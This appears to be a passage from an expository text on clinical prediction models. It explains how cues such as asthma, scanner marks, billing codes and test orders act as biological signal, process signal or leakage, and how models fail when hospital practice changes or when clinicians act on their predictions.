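The records come from a US project in the 1990s that wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on data from 14,199 adults in 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. The models could use 46 facts about each patient, including age, asthma and blood test results. Among the 30% or so of patients that each model rated most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

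Every patient in the data had received hospital care. Cooper and colleagues acknowledged that using the predictions to decide who could go home required assuming that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. A trial that randomly assigned patients to home or hospital would have provided ideal data, but they considered this unethical because some severely ill patients would have been sent home.

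*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a method that produced human-readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

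The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers assumed the networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to correct it, but worried about similar patterns they could not see. For example, pregnant women might also have a low death rate because they receive aggressive treatment. The team decided the networks were too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one number.

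Caruana and colleagues give no figures for the faster care, and none of the 46 inputs records whether a patient went to intensive care. The explanation is plausible, but the models' data cannot confirm it. Patients with asthma might also go to hospital sooner when they have trouble breathing.

Two decades after the project, Caruana and colleagues trained a new kind of model on the same 14,199 patients. It has the form:

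log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ *f*ⱼ(*x*ⱼ) + Σ *f*ⱼₖ(*x*ⱼ, *x*ₖ)

Each *f*ⱼ is a curve that shows how one input, such as age, raises or lowers the risk. The last sum covers 10 pairs of inputs that affect the risk jointly. The model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, and people could inspect every curve.

The new model also gave patients with asthma a lower risk. Asthma has its own term, so an expert can delete the term or change its sign. The curves also showed that the model gave a lower risk to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, a problem the original project had not recognised. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care.

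### A dangerous pattern or a different question

Caruana and colleagues write that the models "incorrectly learn that asthma lowers risk", and they propose editing the model to fix this. In the paper that contains their causal diagram, Lasko and colleagues discuss the case and think Caruana and colleagues misidentify the error.

Lasko and colleagues argue that the models estimated how likely a patient was to survive with the usual hospital care, while the users wanted to know how likely the patient was to survive at home. In their view, the asthma pattern is correct for hospital care, and the error was using the prediction to decide about home care. They note that Cooper's team had stated the necessary assumption, and they criticise the 2015 paper for changing the model's weights instead of pointing out that the assumption was false. Later writers who cited only the 2015 paper blamed machine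 learning for missing the context.

Editing the model is not enough, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when they receive prompt intensive care, but 25% would die at home. Across all patients, 11% die in hospital. A model that predicts 5% for a typical patient with asthma is correct for hospital care. Deleting the asthma term moves the prediction towards 11%, which is too high for hospital care and far too low for home care. An expert can change the term's sign to raise the prediction further, but has to guess by how much because the data include nobody treated at home.

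Lasko and colleagues explain the error better. Their explanation accounts for the models' good results on held-out patients, all of whom had also received hospital care, and it shows that a solution requires evidence about home care. Cooper and colleagues planned to use records from both inpatients and outpatients, though doctors tend to send milder cases home, which makes the two groups hard to compare. They also suggested a trial that would give a random half of clinicians access to the model and compare patient outcomes between the two halves. This would test the model's effect on decisions without sending anyone home at random.

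The 2015 paper is more helpful for finding such errors. Cooper and colleagues had published their assumption, but readers could not tell from the statement alone which patients it was wrong about. A readable rule identified those patients, and Lasko and colleagues agree that this is an advantage of readable models. It is also reasonable to call the pattern dangerous, because some patients with asthma could die if a model recommended home care for them, even if its predictions about hospital care were perfect.

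Asthma was process signal for death in hospital because the lower death rate among patients with asthma came from the care they received. If the label were an asthma attack in the coming year, the same entry in the record would be biological signal.

### Four questions about any cue

A cue therefore has no fixed kind. The kind belongs to the link between the cue and the label, for a particular use of the model. Four questions help to identify it:

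1. What produced the cue?
2. Does it exist at prediction time, in the patients for whom the prediction is meant to be useful?
3. Is it part of the label?
4. Would it still predict the label in the same way if the hospital delivered care differently?

A cue is leakage if it does not yet exist when the model makes its prediction, or if it is part of the label. Otherwise, it is biological signal if its link to the outcome would still hold if care changed, and process signal if it would not. As the asthma case shows, a cue's origin does not determine which kind it is, but people usually need to know the origin to apply these criteria.

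Even careful researchers can get the second question wrong. Cooper and colleagues wanted to predict death from a patient's findings on arrival, but their database recorded the most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours. A doctor deciding whether to admit the patient would not yet have had all of those findings.

In the fourth question, "differently" again means that every patient gets the same tests and treatment, not that medicine improves. A better drug for sepsis might weaken the link between high lactate and death, but lactate would still be biological signal. If every pneumonia patient received the same care, however, asthma would probably predict a higher risk of death.

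The table applies the questions to cues from this section and earlier ones.

| Cue | Label and use | What produced it | Exists in time? | Part of the label? | Link survives equal care? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Death from pneumonia | The body | Yes | No | Yes | Biological |
| Lactate value | Death in hospital, predicted every hour | The body | Yes, after the test | No | Yes | Biological |
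| Lactate order | Death in hospital, predicted every hour | A clinician's worry | Yes | No | No | Process |
| Scanner type | Hip fracture on an X-ray | Staff's choice of machine | Yes | No | No | Process |
| Asthma | Death from pneumonia in hospital | The body | Yes | No | No, it would probably reverse | Process |
| Blood-culture order | Sepsis that nobody suspects yet | A clinician's suspicion | No | In some definitions | No | Leakage |
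| Antibiotic | Onset of Sepsis-3 | A clinician's suspicion | Sometimes | Yes | No | Leakage |
| Chest drain | Pneumothorax that nobody has treated | Treatment | No | No | No | Leakage |
| Discharge code for cardiac arrest | Death in hospital, predicted on the first day | The body, then a coder | No | No | Yes | Leakage |
| Diabetes code from an earlier stay | Death in hospital, predicted on the first day | The body, then a coder | Yes | No | Mostly | Biological |
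| Ten screening answers | Autistic traits, defined by the total score | The person or a parent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Leakage |

Several of these cues would be classified differently if the model had a different use. If a hospital wanted a list of everyone with a pneumothorax, including patients already under treatment, a chest drain would be process signal. An antibiotic would be process signal in a model that predicts death among patients already receiving treatment for sepsis.

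A single input can also have more than one kind of link to the label. In Caruana and colleagues' model, the risk of death from pneumonia rises with age, mostly for biological reasons, but it also jumps slightly at about 67 and 86. The researchers suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second may reflect doctors treating patients over 85 differently. If so, age carries some process signal as well as biological signal. The researchers warn, however, that the jumps, especially the second, may be artefacts of the model.

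Blood urea, a measure of kidney function, is harder to classify. High values predicted death in the same model, as a doctor would expect. An entry of zero predicted a lower risk, which Caruana and colleagues take as a sign that doctors don't usually order the test for patients who look healthy. But Cooper and colleagues explain that the database recorded both normal and missing results as zero. The lower risk could therefore come from healthy kidneys, from doctors' decisions about whom to test, or from both, and it is impossible to tell from the records how much each contributes.

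A cue's kind depends on the model's use, which developers can write down before they test the model by specifying the label, the moment of prediction, the patients and the decision the model is meant to support. Once the use is fixed, the kind depends on how the hospital works and how the data came about, which other people can check. This makes the classification more precise than the word "shortcut", which depends on what the designers intended.

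Classifying a cue requires knowing what it is. When networks predict race from chest X-rays, leakage is unlikely, because the image is available at prediction time and patients reported their own race. But nobody yet knows which feature of the image the networks use, so the cue could be biological signal, process signal or a mixture of the two.

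## What happens to each kind of cue when practice changes

Developers often find out only after a practice change whether a cue still predicts the label, because this is hard to judge in advance. In a practice change, the hospital starts to deliver or record care in a new way, but the disease stays the same. Examples include new scanners, a new rule about who gets a blood test and new record software. Moving a model to another hospital has a similar effect.

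### Why all three kinds can hold within one health system

Suppose the toy hospital belongs to a group of five that use the same portable scanners, the same record software, and the same rule about which patients are too ill to move. One team of clerks enters the billing codes for all five after patients go home. If the developers test their three models on last year's records from another hospital in the group, each model will again have an AUC of about 0.85.

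The tissue-change model passes because the condition affects the body the same way at both hospitals. The scanner model passes because staff at both follow the same rule, and the billing-code model passes because the clerks have already entered the codes. The developers could truthfully report that all three models worked at a second hospital.

The billing-code model might well pass validation on data from other hospital groups. They also assign codes after discharge, so their archived records contain the codes too. The leak shows up only when the model runs on live records, which don't have the codes yet.

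Adding a second site to the training data doesn't solve the problem either. Lasko and colleagues report that a model's performance then rises at the second site to match the first, but can be nearly random at a third.

### The toy hospital after a change

Suppose the toy hospital starts using the portable scanner for everyone. Every image then has the mark, so the scanner model flags all 1,000 patients. Its sensitivity is 100% and its specificity is 0%, so its AUC, the average of the two, is 0.5. If the hospital sold its portable scanners instead, the model would flag nobody and its AUC would also be 0.5. Staff would quickly notice a model that flags everyone, because of all the alarms, but they might take a long time to notice one that flags nobody.

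The billing-code model fails even if practice stays the same. At the bedside, nobody has entered the code yet, so the model flags nobody and has an AUC of 0.5 from its first day of use.

The tissue-change model does better. Suppose healthier patients start coming to the hospital, and the share with the condition falls from 10% to 2%. Of 1,000 patients, 20 now have the condition. The model still flags 80% of them (16 patients) and 10% of the other 980 (98 patients). Its AUC is still 0.85, but only 16 of its 114 alarms are right, or 14%, compared with 47% before.

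| Model and situation | Sick patients flagged | Well patients flagged | AUC | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three models, on the original test data | 80 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.85 | 47% |
| Scanner mark, half of the remaining patients also get the portable scanner | 90 of 100 | 495 of 900 | 0.68 | 15% |
| Scanner mark, everyone gets the portable scanner | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 0.50 | 10% |
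| Billing code, at the bedside | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 0.50 | No alarms |
| Tissue change, 2% have the condition | 16 of 20 | 98 of 980 | 0.85 | 14% |
| Tissue change, more early cases | 65 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 0.78 | 42% |

A model that still gives a flagged patient a 47% probability when the true figure is 14% is no longer calibrated, meaning its probabilities don't match how often the condition occurs. Bayes' rule can correct them. The odds of having the condition before anyone looks at the image have fallen from 100:900 to 20:980, or to about 0.18 times their old value. Multiplying a flagged patient's old odds, 80:90, by 0.18 gives 0.16, a probability of 14%. Lasko and colleagues agree that differences in prevalence are easy to accommodate, at least in simple linear models. No such correction can help the other two models, because they now give every patient the same score.

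The last row of the table shows a different problem, a change in the mix of patients. Suppose the tissue change is visible in 95% of advanced cases and 50% of early ones, and two thirds of the original patients had advanced disease, which gives the original sensitivity of 80%. If patients start coming in sooner and only a third have advanced disease, sensitivity falls to 65% and the AUC to 0.78. The AUC can also rise at a new hospital if more of its patients have the form of the disease that is easy to detect.

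In general, leakage fails as soon as a model goes into live use, and process signal fails when the process changes. If the new practice reverses the link between a process cue and the outcome, the model can do worse than guessing, as the chest-drain network did with an AUC of 0.226. For biological signal, the main problems are lost calibration and a different mix of disease.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

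Real models usually combine several kinds of cue, which makes their failures harder to interpret. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai in New York. They used another 3,807 X-rays, from a network of hospitals in Indiana, only to test the pneumonia models. The pneumonia label was positive for 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai, 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

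| Training data | AUC at NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on NIH and Mount Sinai together | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both collections had an AUC of 0.931 on the joint test data, but only 0.733 and 0.805 on the two parts. The joint AUC can be higher because it also compares sick patients from one hospital with well patients from the other. In nearly three quarters of all the pairs compared, the sick patient was from Mount Sinai and the well one from NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the images and ranked Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, and it had an AUC of 0.861.

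Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital an image came from, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from NIH and Mount Sinai. The metal tokens that technicians place on patients to mark left or right differed between hospitals, but the network could identify the hospital without them, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to do so with at least 95% certainty.

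Most of the fall from 0.931 on the joint data to 0.815 in Indiana probably reflects an inflated joint score rather than a failure to transport, because the network did at least as well in Indiana as the networks trained on one collection. *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts* studies the same problem in clinical text and calls it confounding by provenance.

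To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five training sets, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In each set, 5% of the 20,000 patients had pneumonia, but the researchers varied how many of those cases came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
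| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network did equally well on familiar hospitals and in Indiana. The more the rates differed, the better it did on the familiar hospitals and the worse it appeared to do in Indiana. The inflated performance at the familiar hospitals is clear, but the drop in Indiana is less certain because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals for Indiana overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 with equal rates and 0.552 to 0.730 in the worst case.

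The hospital was mainly a process cue here. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable X-rays of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, whereas all the Indiana patients were outpatients. However, some of the difference in pneumonia rates came from the labels, because a program at Mount Sinai marked an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. All these differences badly worsened calibration. The calibration slope, which should be 1, was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network at NIH and 10.4 for the NIH network at Mount Sinai.

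A model built for a single hospital can have the same problem. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, the preprint of the same study, describe a network that identified whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from a ward or the emergency department. It was right for all 6,254 test images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm machines, whose images the hospital stored with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this difference only when they looked through the images. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so a pneumonia network could have used the make of the machine as a cue. That cue would stop working if the hospital bought the same machines for both.

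These experiments show that process signal can improve a network's predictions, but they do not show that removing it helps. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) provides some evidence that it does. It describes a pneumonia network trained to ignore whether an X-ray was taken front-to-back or back-to-front. This network predicted better at outside hospitals than an ordinary network did.

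### New record software in Boston

A change in practice can also break a model that stays in the same hospital. In 2008, the Boston hospital that supplies the data for the MIMIC databases replaced its intensive care software, CareVue, with MetaVision. CareVue had stored heart rate as item 211, and MetaVision stored it as item 220045. All the other measurements got new numbers too.

Researchers who use the public data usually cannot see the effect, because the hospital shifts each patient's dates by a random amount to protect privacy. Nestor, McDermott and colleagues (2019), in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records*, obtained the real years for 21,877 intensive care stays. They used the first 24 hours of data to predict death in intensive care. For each year from 2003 onward, they trained models on all earlier years and tested them on that year.

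The models received 181 laboratory results and vital signs in two forms. In the raw form, each item number was a separate input. In the grouped form, experts had sorted the items into 68 clinical categories, so both item numbers for heart rate fed the same input. The table shows the largest fall in AUC between the first test year and any later one. The LSTM and the GRU-D are neural networks designed for data that arrive over time.

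| Model | Largest fall, raw items | Largest fall, grouped items |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.07 |

The performance of models using the raw items dropped sharply after the software change. Most did not recover quickly, even with yearly retraining. The GRU-D began to recover once it had about two years of new data.

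A random split of the data largely hides the problem, because the training data then include records from both systems. With raw items, the random forest had an AUC of 0.82 on a random split and an average of 0.76 when Nestor and colleagues tested it year by year. With grouped items, the two figures were 0.86 and 0.85.

This failure doesn't fit the toy hospital's pattern, because heart rate is a biological signal. It presumably predicted death as well in 2009 as in 2007, but a model that took heart rate from item 211 no longer received any values. The grouped models did better because the experts had reconnected the measurement to the input.

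The grouped inputs also included process signal, because they indicated whether staff had taken each measurement and how long ago. That information probably survived the change too, because new software doesn't necessarily alter which patients doctors worry about. The study doesn't show how much each kind of cue contributed, so a small fall in AUC doesn't prove that the grouped models relied on physiology.

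Slower changes can affect calibration more than ranking. Nestor and colleagues cite work by Davis and colleagues on models that predict acute kidney injury in hospital patients. Over nine years, the models largely maintained their performance, but calibration got worse for several types of model. One would expect this if the cues were mostly biological and the patients gradually changed, but process signal could produce the same result in a hospital whose routines stayed much the same.

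### When the label changes as well

A model can score lower in an external test because the new hospital defines the label differently. This happened to some extent in the best-known evaluation of Epic's original sepsis model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUC of 0.63 across 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model sent alerts for 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those with sepsis.

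Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In an article from the university's health policy institute, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and timed its onset by when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team mainly used clinical criteria and excluded alerts that came after clinicians had already intervened. Singh says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the two teams disagreed about how to define sepsis and when it began.

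The timing alone could explain a difference this large. In Kamran and colleagues' later study of the same model and hospital, moving the cut-off from discharge to the sepsis criteria lowered the AUC by 0.25. The AUC of 0.63 is therefore good evidence that the model did poorly at Michigan, but we can't tell from it how much performance was lost in the move there.

A comparison between hospitals is more informative if they all use the same label. In the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, four health systems defined sepsis the same way, and the original model's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Something other than the definition must explain that range, such as differences in patients, length of stay or how staff order tests.

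The same study shows that an alert threshold may not carry over to another hospital system even when the model ranks patients well. All four systems had adjusted Epic's updated model to their own past data. To catch 60% of septic patients, Michigan had to send alerts at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. At these thresholds, 13% of Michigan's alerts and 25% of Emory's were right. If Emory had copied Michigan's threshold, its staff would have received many more alerts than needed to reach the same target.

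The way researchers count predictions can also create an apparent drop in performance. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the updated Epic model on 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis, and 0.62 when they counted every prediction separately. Two hospitals that count differently could therefore publish these two figures for a model that works equally well in both.

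### Pooling data from many institutions

Developers often respond to a model's poor performance in new settings by training on data from more hospitals. The added data cover more varied patients and machines, but they can also make the hospital itself a useful cue, as happened with the pneumonia networks.

*When multi-institutional dataset aggregation masks shortcut-like behavior in foundation models for medical imaging* (Germani, Zeineddine and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in ten collections of mammograms. The team trained classifiers on the output of existing foundation models, which they left unchanged. According to Luu and Tuchinov's summary in *Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure* (2026), classifiers trained on the combined data failed in different ways on different collections, with varying error rates, confidence and calibration. An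 earlier conference paper, *Bias and Generalizability of Foundation Models Across Datasets in Breast Mammography* (2025), found that combining collections improved overall performance but left gaps between groups of patients.

A single overall score can hide such differences because it averages over the collections and also rises when a model can tell them apart. If Zech and colleagues had published only the overall AUC of 0.931, readers could not have known that the network reached 0.733 on the NIH patients. Reporting the AUC for each hospital separately removes the advantage of recognising the hospital, though a network can still exploit differences between departments.

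Pathology has a similar problem because laboratories cut, stain and scan tissue differently. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, researchers in the 2026 study *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* could identify the hospital a slide came from with 88% to 98% accuracy, using features that foundation models computed. In one case, a model that relied on features specific to the hospital confidently mislabelled clearly malignant tissue.

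That case is stronger evidence than the 88% to 98%, because a network can carry information about the source of an image without using it. Ghosh, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *When Cell Crops Share a Parent*, studied networks that classify cervical cells cropped from larger microscope pictures. The networks scored higher if their training data included other cells from the same pictures. Their features also revealed which picture a cell came from, about 100 times as often as chance. But when the researchers erased 82% of the source information that a simple classifier could read, the higher scores were unchanged, so the networks must have achieved them some other way.

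### Process signal that travels, and biological signal that does not

Process signal can remain predictive at distant hospitals if they all follow the same practices. Zech and colleagues point out that some traces of medical management, such as chest drains, may exist everywhere. Doctors around the world use drains, so a network that detects them could pass an external test almost anywhere. Patients' positioning may have been another such cue in the COVID-19 X-rays.

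Orders for tests can travel for the same reason. If national guidance tells doctors to measure lactate whenever they suspect sepsis, a lactate order will predict sepsis at every hospital that follows the guidance. But if new guidance then recommends the test for all emergency patients, the cue will weaken at all of those hospitals at about the same time. Test results from a hundred hospitals under the old guidance would have given no warning of this. (A model can also change practice through its own alerts, which is a separate problem.)

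Biological signal can fail at a new hospital if the instrument or the record distorts it. Suppose the toy hospital buys scanners that blur fine detail, so that the tissue change is visible in 40 of the 100 sick patients instead of 80. If the false alarms stay the same, the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.65, although the patients' biology is unchanged. Laboratory records can distort the signal in simpler ways. Lasko and colleagues note that hospitals may report the same test in different units, or use different codes for equivalent tests even when they share a coding system. A creatinine of 1.0 milligrams per decilitre is the same result as 88 micromoles per litre, but a model trained on the first unit would process 88 as 88 milligrams per decilitre, which is an impossible value.

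The clearest way to isolate the effect of an instrument is to use several instruments on the same people. Luu and Tuchinov cite an experiment by Navarro-González and colleagues, who scanned the brains of 20 people on eight MRI machines. Networks trained on information about anatomy or age gave consistent results across the machines, but networks trained on the images alone did not.

Luu and Tuchinov's own study suggests why such failures are hard to repair. They tested eight methods of turning a brain scan into a list of numbers, most of them existing networks, on 4,167 scans from 17 public datasets. The main task was to identify the type of MRI scan. The numbers from all eight methods contained enough information to do this within each dataset, but most methods failed when the researchers trained a classifier on 16 datasets and tested it on the one left out.

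To find the cause, the researchers treated each list of numbers as a point in space and compared the average positions of different groups. For sex, they took the direction from the average woman's scan to the average man's in each dataset. If this direction is the same in every dataset, a rule learned on some datasets will work on the next. In most of the networks, the directions for both scan type and sex differed between datasets. Shifting the datasets to a common centre couldn't fix this, because it doesn't change the directions.

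The datasets also differed in patients' ages and diseases and in how the images were processed, so the scanners may not be solely responsible. But the result shows that even when sex, a fact about the body, is easy to read from scans in one dataset, what a network learns about it may not transfer to another. Making a network ignore where an image came from also has limits. That approach helped the pneumonia network that learned to ignore the X-ray view, but on the brain scans, Luu and Tuchinov tried four methods of removing the dataset's signature, and none improved recognition of the scan type in a new dataset.

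## What happens when clinicians act on the predictions

When clinicians start to act on a model's predictions, they can change the data their hospital produces, even if its scanners, software and testing rules stay the same. If a flag prompts a doctor to treat a patient who would otherwise have died, the records will show a flagged patient who survived. This is reliance, in which clinicians' decisions based on the model's output alter the data and outcomes that people later use to judge the model.

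Hospitals usually buy prediction models in the hope that clinicians will act on them. The effect of doing so depends on the kind of cue behind the prediction. Acting on biological signal mostly changes what happens to the patient. Acting on process signal can also change the signal itself, because clinicians produce it. When a prediction relies on label leakage, there is usually nothing left for clinicians to act on.

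### Alerts that arrive after the fact

The toy hospital's billing-code model flags nobody at the bedside, so the main danger is false reassurance. If nurses believe the model would flag anyone in danger, they may check all their patients less often, because none are flagged.

Other leaks, such as antibiotic orders in a sepsis model, do produce live alerts, but usually too late to change the treatment.

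A leaking model can look dependable because nobody can act on its predictions in time to affect outcomes. An analyst who tests the billing-code model on the next year's completed records will get an AUC of 0.85 again.

### A model that repeats the doctor's suspicion

Process signal is often available in time to make a prediction, but it lasts only while clinicians keep acting on their own suspicions. Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021) measured how well a model can predict from such actions in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*. They used billing records from 973 American hospitals, which list what staff did for each patient, such as a heart tracing, a blood culture or a dose of aspirin. The records contain no test results, vital signs or notes.

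The researchers used 42.9 million hospital stays of more than one day. They gave a neural network each patient's charges from the first calendar day, demographic details such as age and insurance type, and admission details such as whether it was an emergency. They compared its scores with those of a published model that used full medical records.

| Outcome | AUC with first-day charges | AUC with full records |
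|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Stay of about a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |

The comparison is loose because the two models covered different patients. The published model covered 216,221 patients at two hospitals, and its developers tuned it to each hospital. It also used a full 24 hours of data, whereas the other model had only half an hour of charges for a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm.

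Similar scores also don't prove that the two models relied on the same cues. A hospital bills for a breathing machine when a patient can't breathe well enough alone, so charges partly reflect the patient's physical condition. Still, the study is strong evidence that a model can predict death well without laboratory results or vital signs.

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues want developers to beat these scores before claiming that a model can guide decisions about individual patients. That is a sensible minimum, but it isn't enough, because full records also include notes and the time of each order, so the extra accuracy may come from more process signal.

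Their main example is a doctor who suspects a condition with a poor outlook and orders a test for it. The result is normal, so the doctor rules the condition out. A model that has learned to predict risk from test orders may still rate the patient as high risk because the order is on record, and its estimate is unlikely to improve until the doctor's next steps are recorded too.

The doctor may then trust the model and look for whatever it has supposedly found. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues point out that this departure from normal practice makes the live data differ from the training data. Any further tests are orders too, so they might raise the patient's estimated risk again, which could lead to more tests although nobody has found anything wrong. This is worse than the double counting in the hip-fracture simulation, where the doctor's original suspicion still held.

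Relying on a model can also lead clinicians to do less themselves. Suppose staff at the toy hospital come to trust the scanner model. For half of their patients, they stop judging who is too ill to move and send everyone to the radiology department, expecting the model to pick out the sick ones. The number of patients with the portable scanner's mark falls from 80 to 40 among the 100 sick patients, and from 90 to 45 among the 900 others. The AUC falls from 0.85 to about 0.68.

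Staff might not notice, because 47% of alarms (40 of 85) are still right. But 60 of the sick patients now get no alarm, up from 20. If staff stopped making the judgement altogether, the model would flag nobody.

Some uses don't have this problem. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that administrators could use such predictions to plan staffing, since a forecast of how many very sick patients the hospital has tonight can be useful even if it gives doctors no new information. They also suggest comparing a model based on doctors' actions with one based directly on the scans. If the first predicts low risk and the second predicts high risk, someone should look at the scan again.

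### When treatment changes the outcome

Suppose the toy hospital's label is now death within 30 days instead of a diagnosis. Under current care, 100 of the 1,000 patients would die. The tissue-change model flags 80 of those 100 and 90 of the 900 who would survive.

The hospital starts giving all 170 flagged patients a drug that nobody there received before, and the drug prevents 40 of the 80 deaths. Those 40 patients were flagged but survived, so they now count as false alarms. Sensitivity falls from 80% to 67% (40 of 60 deaths) and specificity from 90% to 86% (810 of 940 survivors), so the AUC falls to 0.76.

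Suppose instead that the doctors take a flag to mean that treatment is futile. They stop giving flagged patients a treatment that everyone used to get, and 40 more of those patients die. These 40 would have been false alarms but now count as correct predictions. Sensitivity rises to 86% (120 of 140) and specificity to 94% (810 of 860), which gives an AUC of 0.90.

| What doctors do with the flag | Deaths among 170 flagged | Deaths among 830 unflagged | AUC | Death rate if flagged |
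|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 20 | 0.85 | 47% |
| Give an effective drug | 40 | 20 | 0.76 | 24% |
| Withhold an effective treatment | 120 | 20 | 0.90 | 71% |

The AUC falls when acting on the flags prevents 40 deaths and rises when it causes 40. If the drug had prevented all 80 deaths, the AUC would have been 0.41, which is worse than guessing.

In all three cases, the tissue change predicts just as well who would die under the old care. Nobody can confirm this from the new records, because the flagged patients no longer receive the old care. The arithmetic would be the same if the flag were based on the scanner mark, as long as staff kept using the scanner in the same way.

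### Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies

In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) worked out when a model can hurt patients and still keep a good score. They consider a model *f* that estimates the probability of an outcome *Y* from one patient feature, *X*. Doctors treat a patient if *f*(*X*) is above a threshold λ. The outcome can be good, such as surviving a year, or bad, such as a heart attack.

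They define two properties. A model with its threshold is self-fulfilling if its AUC under the new treatment policy is at least as high as under the old one:

AUC(new policy) ≥ AUC(old policy)

A model is harmful to a group of patients if their expected outcome is worse under the new policy than under the old one. A model can have one property without the other, and the dangerous case is a model with both.

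The proofs make strong assumptions. They assume that the treatment, outcome and feature are each binary, and that doctors treated either everybody or nobody before they had the model. They also assume that treatment afterwards depends on the feature, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

Under these assumptions, treatment changes for only one of the two groups. The AUC rises if the change pushes the groups' outcomes further apart and falls if it brings them closer together. Anyone who knows the old policy and the kind of outcome can therefore tell from the change in AUC whether using the model helped or harmed patients.

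| Outcome the model predicts | Whom doctors now treat | Old policy | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, such as survival | Patients with a good outlook | Treat everybody | Harm | Benefit |
| Good, such as survival | Patients with a good outlook | Treat nobody | Benefit | Harm |
| Bad, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | Treat everybody | Benefit | Harm |
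| Bad, such as a heart attack | Patients at high risk | Treat nobody | Harm | Benefit |

The toy hospital's new drug is an example of the last row, where a falling AUC means that patients benefited. The withheld treatment is an example of the top row, because predicting death and predicting survival are the same task with the labels swapped.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues illustrate the top row with radiotherapy for patients dying of cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for patients who are likely to live at least six months. A model predicts this from how fast the tumour grows, and correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds the treatment from the patients it would have helped. They die even sooner, and the model separates them from patients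 with slow-growing tumours better than before.

The tumour's growth rate is a biological signal, and the model used it correctly to predict survival. The error, as in the pneumonia project's asthma case, was to use a prediction that was correct under one kind of care to guide a different kind of care.

The example is hypothetical, but doctors do sometimes treat patients less aggressively because of a poor prognosis. The paper cites prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which are meant to spare patients treatment that probably won't help. The paper doesn't show that those scores have harmed anyone.

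If a treatment helps patients with good and poor predicted outlooks alike, but doctors give it only to those with a good one, the model is always self-fulfilling, regardless of its accuracy on past data. Whether it is harmful depends only on who gains or loses the treatment and how the treatment affects them. The usual way of approving models therefore doesn't protect against this harm, even when external validation is excellent. In simulations with treatment effects that the researchers consider ordinary, some harmful policies raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

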